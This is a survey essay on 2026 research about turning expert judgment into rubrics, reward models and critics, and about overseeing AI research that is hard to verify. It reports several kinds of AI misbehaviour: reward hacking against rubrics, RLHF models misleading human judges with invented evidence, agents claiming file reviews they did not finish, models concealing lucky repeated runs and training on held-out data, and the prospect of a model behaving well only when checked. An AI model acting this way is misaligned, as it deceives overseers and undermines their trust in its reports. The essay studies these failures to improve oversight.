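Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model score business proposals the way nine experts had. Three experts researched language technology and six worked in the IT industry. AI systems had generated the proposals from patents, and the experts had scored them on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Afterwards, the experts filled in a questionnaire in which they described their backgrounds and how they scored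 each quality, and explained the scores they would give to some sample proposals.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards. They first gave it no examples, then put a few of an expert's scored proposals in its prompt. They also fine-tuned it on the expert's scores and tried model editing, which makes a targeted change to a small part of a model. For the editing, they used scored proposals and different amounts of text from the questionnaire. The table shows how often, in percent, the model's score exactly matched the expert's.

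| Expert | No examples | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Editing: background | Editing: background and criteria | Editing: background, criteria and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 42 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| B | 23 | 44 | 44 | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 46 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| E | 18 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| F | 15 | 23 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 25 |
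| G | 15 | 19 | 31 | 32 | 18 | 22 |
| H | 14 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| I | 14 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 34 | 26 |
| Average | 16 | 27 | 33 | 29 | 26 | 24 |

Scored examples in the prompt improved accuracy for all nine experts. Adding an expert's stated criteria during editing lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one.

A proposal paired with an expert's score is a demonstration of judging, so people can teach judgment by example, just as they can teach behavior. Reward models learn from examples of this kind.

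The size of the improvement is uncertain because the model seems to have scored different test cases with and without examples. For instance, Expert C's results are consistent with 1 correct score out of 43 without examples and 6 out of 55 with them.

### Why the criteria may not have helped

Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on tacit knowledge that their criteria left out. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, and their standard may have changed in between. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same and the rest moved by one point, so even a perfect description of an expert's current standard would not have reproduced all her old scores.

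The samples were also small. For experts C and F, the drop amounts to a single score. If the criteria made no difference and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a drop, at least seven of the eight changes would be drops about 3.5% of the time. Without C and F, five of the six changes are drops, and at least five would be drops about 11% of the time.

Editing may also be a poor way to teach a model from text. Researchers have mostly used it to change particular facts rather than to teach a method such as how to score proposals. Lin and colleagues did not report results with an expert's criteria simply placed in the prompt, where instructions to a language model normally go. The model was also weak at the task. Across the editing experiments, it matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4% of the time, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than 25 points.

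The study is therefore better evidence that examples can teach judgment than that words can't.

### The same words in different hands

Written criteria also depend on how the reader applies them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied a collection of human ratings in which people scored pairs of answers on several criteria and also gave an overall judgment. They used a rule that picks a winner only if one answer is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule contradicted a person's overall judgment in 0.6% of cases when applied to that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when applied to other people's scores for the same answers.

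The criteria and the rule were the same both times, so the difference came from how people applied the criteria. Some people may have adjusted their scores to suit the answer they already preferred, which would make the 0.6% too low. Even so, a developer who lets someone else apply the nurse's criteria may lose much of the nurse's judgment.

Criteria can also conflict. Suppose the nurse's rubric has two criteria: a reply should promise nothing the staff can't deliver, and it should leave the patient less afraid. Reply A meets only the first and reply B only the second. If the first has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, A scores 0.4 higher, and reversing the weights puts B ahead by the same amount. Without weights, the rubric doesn't determine which reply is better.

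Models often pick a winner anyway. Pan and colleagues gave six models 1,345 conflicts of this kind and told them not to choose a winner or invent weights. With reasoning turned off, the models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Models that reasoned first almost always obeyed. But when the instructions did not say how to resolve conflicts, even the recent GPT-6.1-sol failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 cases. A developer could then mistake the model's view of how much each criterion matters for the nurse's.

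Raters may also share conventions that nobody has written down. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several models the same criteria for scoring essays by language learners. Three general-purpose language models matched the human score between 14% and 30% of the time, while individual raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time. On this and six other sets of graded ratings, the models agreed with one another more than with people, and on most sets they scored more harshly. The human raters may have learned to forgive mistakes that the criteria did not mention. Another possible explanation is that they worked from the original instructions, while the models got the researchers' version.

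However, Decider, a model Perplexity had fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers, matched the human essay scores up to 51% of the time using the same criteria. The written criteria may be enough for a reader with the right training.

### Learning from full evaluations

A rubric states general criteria, while an evaluation of one piece of work also shows how the expert applied them. Ye and Benton (2026) compared the two in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using a strong model in place of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 evaluated Qwen3-8B's short stories in one setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 evaluated Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for alignment experiments in the other. Both expert models wrote a detailed evaluation before giving each score.

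Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, but it required on the order of 100,000 evaluations, more than any human expert could supply. Ye and Benton therefore used a copy of the weaker model as a reward model and taught it to judge as the expert did. They measured how much of the gain from direct training this recovered, so 80% for stories means about 31 of the 39 points.

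Training against a reward model eventually leads to over-optimization, in which the measured score keeps rising while real quality falls. To limit this, the researchers repeatedly collected expert evaluations of the model's latest work and used them to update the reward model.

| What guided the reward model | Gain recovered, stories | Gain recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's basic grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
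| Rubrics, revised during training | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer evaluations | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on full written evaluations | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert model wrote the rubrics after reading ten pieces of work, along with its own and the weaker model's evaluations of them. For research plans, its rubrics did no better than the basic instructions. In both settings, revising the rubrics after the first round brought little further improvement.

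Training on the scores alone also worked poorly. A reward model that learned only to predict the scores led to over-optimization within 200 training steps after every update, even though it had as many evaluations to learn from as the best version for stories. A reward model that learned from the written evaluations without the scores recovered about 80%, the same as one that learned from both.

What Lin's experts wrote seemed to do harm, while here the written evaluations mattered more than the scores. Part of the reason may be that Lin's experts mostly described their general standards. Opus instead discussed the strengths and weaknesses of individual stories, which both demonstrates its judgments and explains them.

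The tests also differed. Lin and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with an expert on a fixed set of proposals. Ye and Benton trained another model against the judge, which gives that model thousands of chances to find the judge's mistakes. A few examples may be enough for the first test but not for the second, which is harder. When Ye and Benton put five full evaluations in the reward model's prompt, over-optimization came even sooner than with rubrics. Examples specific to each story topic worked better and recovered about 35%.

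### Why a model's explanations may carry more than a person's

Opus wrote its reasons before giving a score, so the text could influence the score, whereas Lin's experts explained their scores long afterwards. A person can also write reasons first, but this may distort their judgment, as it apparently did for the students who tasted jam.

The model that read the evaluations also resembled the one that wrote them. Both had learned from human text and probably used words such as "predictable" or "flat" in similar ways, whereas the nurse's words may depend on experience that a model has never had. Opus could also write thousands of evaluations, while the nurse would probably start repeating herself after the first fifty.

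An explanation only has to help another model predict the expert's verdicts, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the expert reached them. For research plans, Opus could reason at length before writing its evaluation, and Ye and Benton left that reasoning out of the training text. Haiku still learned enough from the evaluations to recover the whole gain.

These results therefore show how well an expert's written evaluations can work when the expert is unusually good at writing them. A human expert might do much worse. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but the difference between rubrics and full evaluations was large.

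### Writing a rubric from someone's choices

When experts can't describe their own standard, someone else may be able to work it out from their verdicts. OpenAI's ARGO does this for reward models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a search with four repeated steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
2. A second model uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers.
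3. Training makes the first model more likely to write rubrics whose verdicts match the reward model's.
4. The first model's instructions are updated with what worked and what didn't.

The search compares probabilities as well as winners. If the reward model gives answer A probability p of winning and the judge with the rubric gives it probability q, the penalty is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

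If p is 80%, the penalty is zero for a rubric that leads the judge to 80%, about 0.09 for one that leads the judge to 60%, and about 0.83 for one that leads the judge to 20%.

ARGO thus puts people's judgments into words from the outside, much as two psychologists wrote down a rule that professional chick sexers had not stated. It can also uncover preferences that people might be reluctant to state. One reward model had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubric ranked usable content, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described this content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric also favored answers that accept the user's premise and sound confident. Another reward model had learned from people who knew OpenAI's policies well, and its rubric gave more weight to accuracy and to following instructions exactly.

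For the ordinary users, rubrics fitted to the reward model's verdicts were about 76% accurate on new cases, compared with about 64% for rubrics fitted directly to people's choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model had averaged out some of the noise in those choices, as Goldberg's formulas did for clinicians. The rubrics fitted to the reward model still missed about a quarter of its verdicts, perhaps because some of what it had learned can't be put into a rubric, or because the judge misapplied the wording.

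The rubrics for the people who knew the policies became simpler as the search went on. Early ones contained many overrides, such as a cap on the score of any answer with an invented citation. Later ones dropped most of these, let the judge weigh an answer's strengths and faults, and predicted the reward model's verdicts better. Apparently, a rubric can work better when it leaves more to the judge.

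A developer could collect a few thousand of the nurse's choices, train a reward model on them and search for a rubric that matches the model. The nurse might then remove "sounds warm" because it reflects a habit she does not endorse, even if she could not have written the rubric herself. But a criterion can predict her choices without being her reason for them, and Sodhi and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting such a rubric and training on it leads to better behavior.

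### Recognizing good answers and listing them

Whoever writes a rubric has to decide in advance what will count as good, including in replies nobody has thought of yet. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that this is harder for language models than judging answers one at a time. They did not test people, but the two tasks differ in much the same way for a nurse.

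In one experiment, models saw 15 words and a simple rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. They either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. The researchers scored both with F1, a measure that penalizes wrong inclusions and omissions. If six words fit and a model lists four, three of them correctly, its F1 is

2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6.

Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing. But smaller models from the same family scored nearly 1 when they wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before it answered also almost closed the gap. Models therefore have an easy way to narrow the gap when there is a compact rule, but the nurse may not have such a rule.

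Her rubric may be more like a set of tests for computer code. A programmer writing tests has to decide what correct code should do in various cases, often from a loose description. Four models that were good at judging code wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. In a closer look at one model's test sets, 70% ran properly but rejected a known correct solution because the model had gotten the expected results wrong. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 write better tests but did not help GPT-5.1.

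Omissions are also hard to notice. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer lists, models spotted wrong answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A colleague who reads the nurse's rubric can object to a bad criterion but may not think of the good replies the rubric would reject. For instance, if the rubric requires every reply to ask what the patient fears, it will reject good replies that don't.

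Known good answers can reveal some of these mistakes. When Chen and colleagues discarded every set of tests that rejected a known correct solution, the remaining sets rejected at most about 5% of other correct solutions, compared with 58% to 92% before. Only 5% to 39% of the sets remained, but the researchers could fix many of the discarded sets by running the known solution and replacing wrong expected results with the right ones.

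A developer could check a rubric in the same way, using replies by the nurse that had calmed real patients. Her demonstrations would help correct her explanation without her judging anything. The check would be weaker for replies unlike hers. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the surviving tests from one model rejected 1% of correct solutions written by models of the same family, but 6% of those written by models from other families.

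### Training against a rubric

Mistakes in a rubric matter more once developers use it as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions and had another model check the answers against rubrics.

With a weak checker, the trained model increasingly got credit it did not deserve. In medicine, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A stronger checker reduced such errors but did not solve the problem. Judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges who did not see it preferred the original model's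 on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. About 90% of the weight was for content that should be present, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone.

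*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up separate criteria. Suppose a rubric for the message "My baby has a fever" has one criterion about saying clearly when to seek urgent care and nine about other useful advice, each worth a point. A short answer that gets the urgent-care advice right and includes three other pieces of advice scores 4 out of 10. A long answer that makes the urgent-care advice hard to find but includes eight other pieces scores 8.

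A trained model did something similar, answering that message with more than 10,000 characters and failing both criteria that physicians had written for the case. In medicine overall, the share of rubric points earned by a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another model, not physicians, did the scoring.

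The researchers then grouped the criteria so that each group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. With the same wording, the score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked about as well, at 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped. A rubric's wording therefore matters less than one might expect if the scoring method upsets the balance between the criteria.

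None of these changes restored the model's original score. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset raised the score to 66.3, and those answers also earned more rubric points than the ones from rubric training. The examples may have shown a sense of proportion that was missing from the list of criteria. In science, however, fine-tuning on examples lowered accuracy on a difficult test from 41% to 36%, while training against rubrics raised it to 45%.

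### Changing the criteria during training

Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit by changing it during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduced criteria one at a time. They first trained models to write stories using a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the stories' overall quality rose only until about step 100, then fell as the models began to exploit the criterion.

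Their method adds a criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for 50% and each of the others for 12.5%. The model writes several stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins.

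Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% when the model was trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. Randomly dropping criteria from the fixed rubric raised the 57.5% to 65.7%, and comparing stories in pairs raised it to 69.6%. The trained model kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas training on the fixed rubric stopped helping after a few hundred.

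The method also improved the model's score on health questions, by 14.6% on the full set and by 25.4% on a subset with criteria that several medical professionals had validated. A fixed rubric improved the scores by 8.3% and 7.5%, respectively. The method used only 13 general criteria but did better than training on a separate rubric for each question.

Because the criteria were short and the judge was a copy of the untrained model, much of the standard came from what that model had already learned. But the criteria could not show when to stop using them. Motwani and colleagues found the turning point at step 100 by having a judge compare whole stories. Training on the nurse's criteria would need a similar check on whole replies.

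## Overseeing work that experts can produce but struggle to check

A developer who trains a model on the nurse's criteria will want someone to read whole replies and judge whether they are getting better. If the nurse does this, her verdicts can miss the same things her criteria miss.

### How an unnamed cue gets lost

Suppose the nurse's best replies leave the patient room to say more, and she has never noticed this about them. A model trained with her help could fail to learn it in four stages:

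1. She never mentions it, so it appears neither in her rubric nor in the instructions for an AI assistant that helps her check replies.
2. Reading at her desk, she approves replies that sound warm. Until now, most warm replies have also left the patient room.
3. The reward model learns to predict her approval from warmth, which is easy to detect.
4. Training makes the language model's replies warmer, whether or not they leave the patient room.

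Suppose half of the model's replies sound warm, and 80% of the warm replies and 20% of the others are good. Half of all replies are then good, and a reward model that approves only warm ones is right 80% of the time. If training makes every reply warm without otherwise changing it, the reward model will approve all of them, but only half will be good, so its accuracy will drop to 50% even though the reward model itself hasn't changed.

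Oversight can still work when the nurse can't explain her judgments. At the second stage, she might dislike, without knowing why, a reply that leaves no room, and the reward model could then learn the cue from her choices. But if she can't name the cue, neither the rubric nor the assistant can catch what she overlooks, so oversight fails if her verdicts miss the cue too and no later result exposes the mistake.

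### Answers that convince without being right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe the last two stages. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check it. They could write their own tests and run the program.

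The researchers had first watched such students check programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 tests, all of them simple, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). For the questions about passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

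| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training | Rise in approval of wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

People approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the number of correct answers barely rose. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students thought of.

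The figures are in doubt, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

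*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses got the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

Neither experiment shows that the judges were unable to explain what they missed. A student with ten minutes may not test a program on a very large number, but could easily explain why that test is needed. A model can therefore win approval from rushed judges without doing good work, even when the cue they missed is easy to name. More time would help those students, but it would help the nurse only if she noticed the cue on a slower reading.

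### Three ways to judge research

Alignment research is an important case because developers hope to hand much of it over to AI systems, as Leike proposed. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people can evaluate it. People judge some work mainly by whether a number improved, such as a model's score on a test. This includes much of the research that makes AI systems more capable. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Mathematics also belongs in this category because it has strong methods of checking.

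That leaves conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs don't help much and people have to rely on thinking questions through. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, fields with a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Some alignment research is similar. Nobody can yet experiment on a system far more capable than people, so a researcher may feel that an argument about how one would behave is wrong but be unable to say why or test it.

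Carlsmith is more hopeful about the rest. AI systems could do a lot of empirical alignment research, and some of it could improve methods for judging conceptual research. Similar evaluation problems will also slow the automation of other sciences and capabilities research, so many people will have reason to solve them.

One commenter on the essay objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. He had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thought one of them rested on a false assumption and really measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells. But Carlsmith's division concerns how people evaluate a claim, and scientists can test this explanation once someone has proposed it.

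The commenter also had a worry that is harder to answer. If an AI system reports that something is missing from a paper, he can usually check that, but he can't check a report that nothing is missing.

Another commenter thought that the three categories distract from a simpler scale of how hard work is to verify. In biology, someone with good judgment can eventually gather enough evidence to convince people who lack that judgment. In philosophy this rarely happens, so bad ideas survive and their supporters may hire others who share them. A third commenter pointed out that developers can always check capabilities research against results such as revenue and try again after a failure, whereas an alignment failure might be permanent. If so, other fields' trouble with evaluation is less reassuring.

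### When the original authors grade the work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference. They were unusually well-qualified judges because they had spent months on the same questions.

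The agents did all the engineering, but the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One author objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal existed. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways. The evidence covers only two questions, and stronger models have since appeared. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

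These experts could say a lot about what was wrong with a paper once they had read it. AI reviewers, which the agents consulted throughout, often raised the same problems. For example, an author complained that the traits in one study seemed hand-picked, and the same complaint appeared in the agent's own final review. But the authors had a better sense of which faults mattered most. The AI reviews listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the design.

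Experts also disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences agreed with those of the other pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

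The comparison was between people who had not talked to each other, so partners giving in to one another would not have raised the figure much. Putting reasons into words therefore seems to have helped, although Baig and colleagues also selected the most confident judgments, and some of the original disagreements came from misreading. They then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement on these pairs reached 77%.

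A developer who trained a model on all the original scores would therefore give it a very noisy signal. Keeping only the clear cases would improve the data, but the model would learn least about the close decisions where taste matters most.

### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic could help an expert who can recognize a flaw but would not have found it alone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticize summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics for computer code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic made fewer of these false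 reports than the critic alone.

The critic puts the reason into words, so the expert only has to recognize that it is right. Heimer Carlson recognized the shapes he had been using to sex chicks when two psychologists showed him drawings of them. If a critic told the nurse that a reply gave the patient no room to speak, she might see at once that this was what had bothered her. She could then add it to her rubric, which would fix the first stage of the failure.

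But if a developer trains the critic by rewarding criticisms that the nurse finds convincing, it may learn to point out whatever she already notices. And if she can't tell whether a criticism is right, she may end up deferring to the critic instead of using her own judgment.

### Do models judge better than they produce?

Whether an AI assistant can supply judgment that the expert lacks depends partly on its own generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing good work and recognizing it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could write answers, tell good answers from bad and explain what was wrong. They concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they cannot or do not put into words. So an assistant may have tacit knowledge of its own, and a developer might learn more from its scores than from its criticisms.

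Models can also be better at producing work than at judging it. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues found that models could outperform people at producing text and images, yet did worse than people on tests of understanding, including questions about what the models had just produced. The models in that study are old, but recent ones still have trouble judging research. Claude Fable 5, the best model on Baig and colleagues' 92 pairs of proposals, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50%, although both were among the best models at other tasks.

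Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When they answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each one answered it, a visible feature that can distract from less obvious ones. The test is small, and each model's score could be off by about 10 points.

An AI reviewer may also give similar scores to good and bad papers. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave accepted papers an average of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, a difference of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores presumably helped decide which papers to accept. But the same AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the original authors later rejected, and the agents gave its praise too much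 weight.

The agents' own review tool was stricter, rejecting the papers in every one of about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues took this as a sign that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use such reviews to train models to do better research. However, both papers were bad, so a tool that rejected every paper would have done just as well. To test whether the tool can distinguish good research from bad, someone would have to give it good papers too.

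The gap therefore varies by task. An assistant can help the nurse where its criticisms have proved right on replies that others could check. The nurse has much less reason to trust its judgment of which of two decent replies is better, or how serious a fault is.

### Letting two systems argue

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, with training that rewards the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honest arguments would win even if the judge could not have found the answer alone.

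Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of judges who had not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%.

Debate does not require the expert to state her standard, but somebody still has to put the decisive point into words. In Khan and colleagues' test, debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Debaters who disagree about how a patient would take one of the nurse's replies have no such text to quote, so the nurse has to rely on her own impression again. Conceptual research has the same difficulty whenever debaters disagree about how much weight a consideration deserves.

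Carlsmith doubts that help from AI systems can always make up for missing expertise. He finds it hard to imagine that such help would let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. These workers would lack knowledge that other people could explain, given enough time. An expert with tacit knowledge, by contrast, has the relevant experience but may not be able to connect the arguments to it.

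### Judging how the work was done

A hospital manager who can't assess a nurse's conversations can still look at her training and record. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Developers can test how an AI system behaves on tasks they can check and use the results to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. They can also try to examine what is happening inside it.

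Nobody has to state what makes the unchecked work good, but developers need reason to think good behavior will carry over to that work. Anthropic's experience with training on cases like the test shows that good behavior may not carry over. A system that deliberately misled its developers would be even harder to predict, because it could choose to behave well only where it expected them to check.

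Some questions about process, such as whether a model opened a file, need no expertise to answer, but a person who reads only the model's report can be misled. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) had 12 models review sets of files, then compared their final reports with records of what they had done. The models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap, so about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of models that had read every file.

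Records were also important in a test by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

Both reported better results than these because they repeated nearly identical training runs and got lucky. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will beat the baseline by about 1.2 points on average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention its repeats. Both also made their methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye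 conclude that a person would have to carefully check all the research such a system produces.

An expert can state the rule against picking the luckiest run, so a developer can give that rule to an AI assistant that reads the records. This check catches careless or dishonest work, but it doesn't identify good work, because an honest and complete record can describe a badly chosen experiment.

### Waiting for results

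When results are available, people may not need to explain what good judgment consists of. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The researchers scored the final product on test data that the model had not seen. They also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and compared each model with the best expert attempt.

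They measured efficiency as a ratio:

compute the expert needed to reach a score / compute the model needed to reach it.

The ratio is the computing time an expert needs divided by the computing time the model needs to match the expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what took an expert 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025, the best models' ratio has doubled about every three months.

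No expert in this test rated a proposed experiment or explained why it was a good idea. In the test with research proposals, by contrast, models had to match researchers' preferences and mostly did no better than chance. The two results are compatible, since a model may choose experiments well when it can see the results and try again, but predict poorly what experts will think of a proposal. The experts' preferences may also have been a poor guide to which proposals would have worked.

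Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a clear score, which on Carlsmith's account are the easiest kind to evaluate. The score alone was still not enough, because some models broke the rules, for instance by training on data reserved for checking their progress. An AI auditor looked for such cases, and the researchers confirmed each one themselves.

When research is harder to measure, its outcomes are slower and more ambiguous. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This test does not require experts to explain their taste either, but it rewards a model for predicting what a field will do, including its fashions, so a good proposal that researchers ignored would score badly.

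People may be unable to judge conceptual alignment research by its outcomes. If an argument is about how a very powerful system would behave, there might be no decisive evidence until someone builds the system, and by then it could be too late to use that evidence.

The outcomes of the nurse's work appear much sooner. A developer could record what patients say after each kind of reply and whether they sleep, without asking the nurse to explain or judge anything. But a false promise can also help a patient sleep, and he may die before anyone learns it was false.
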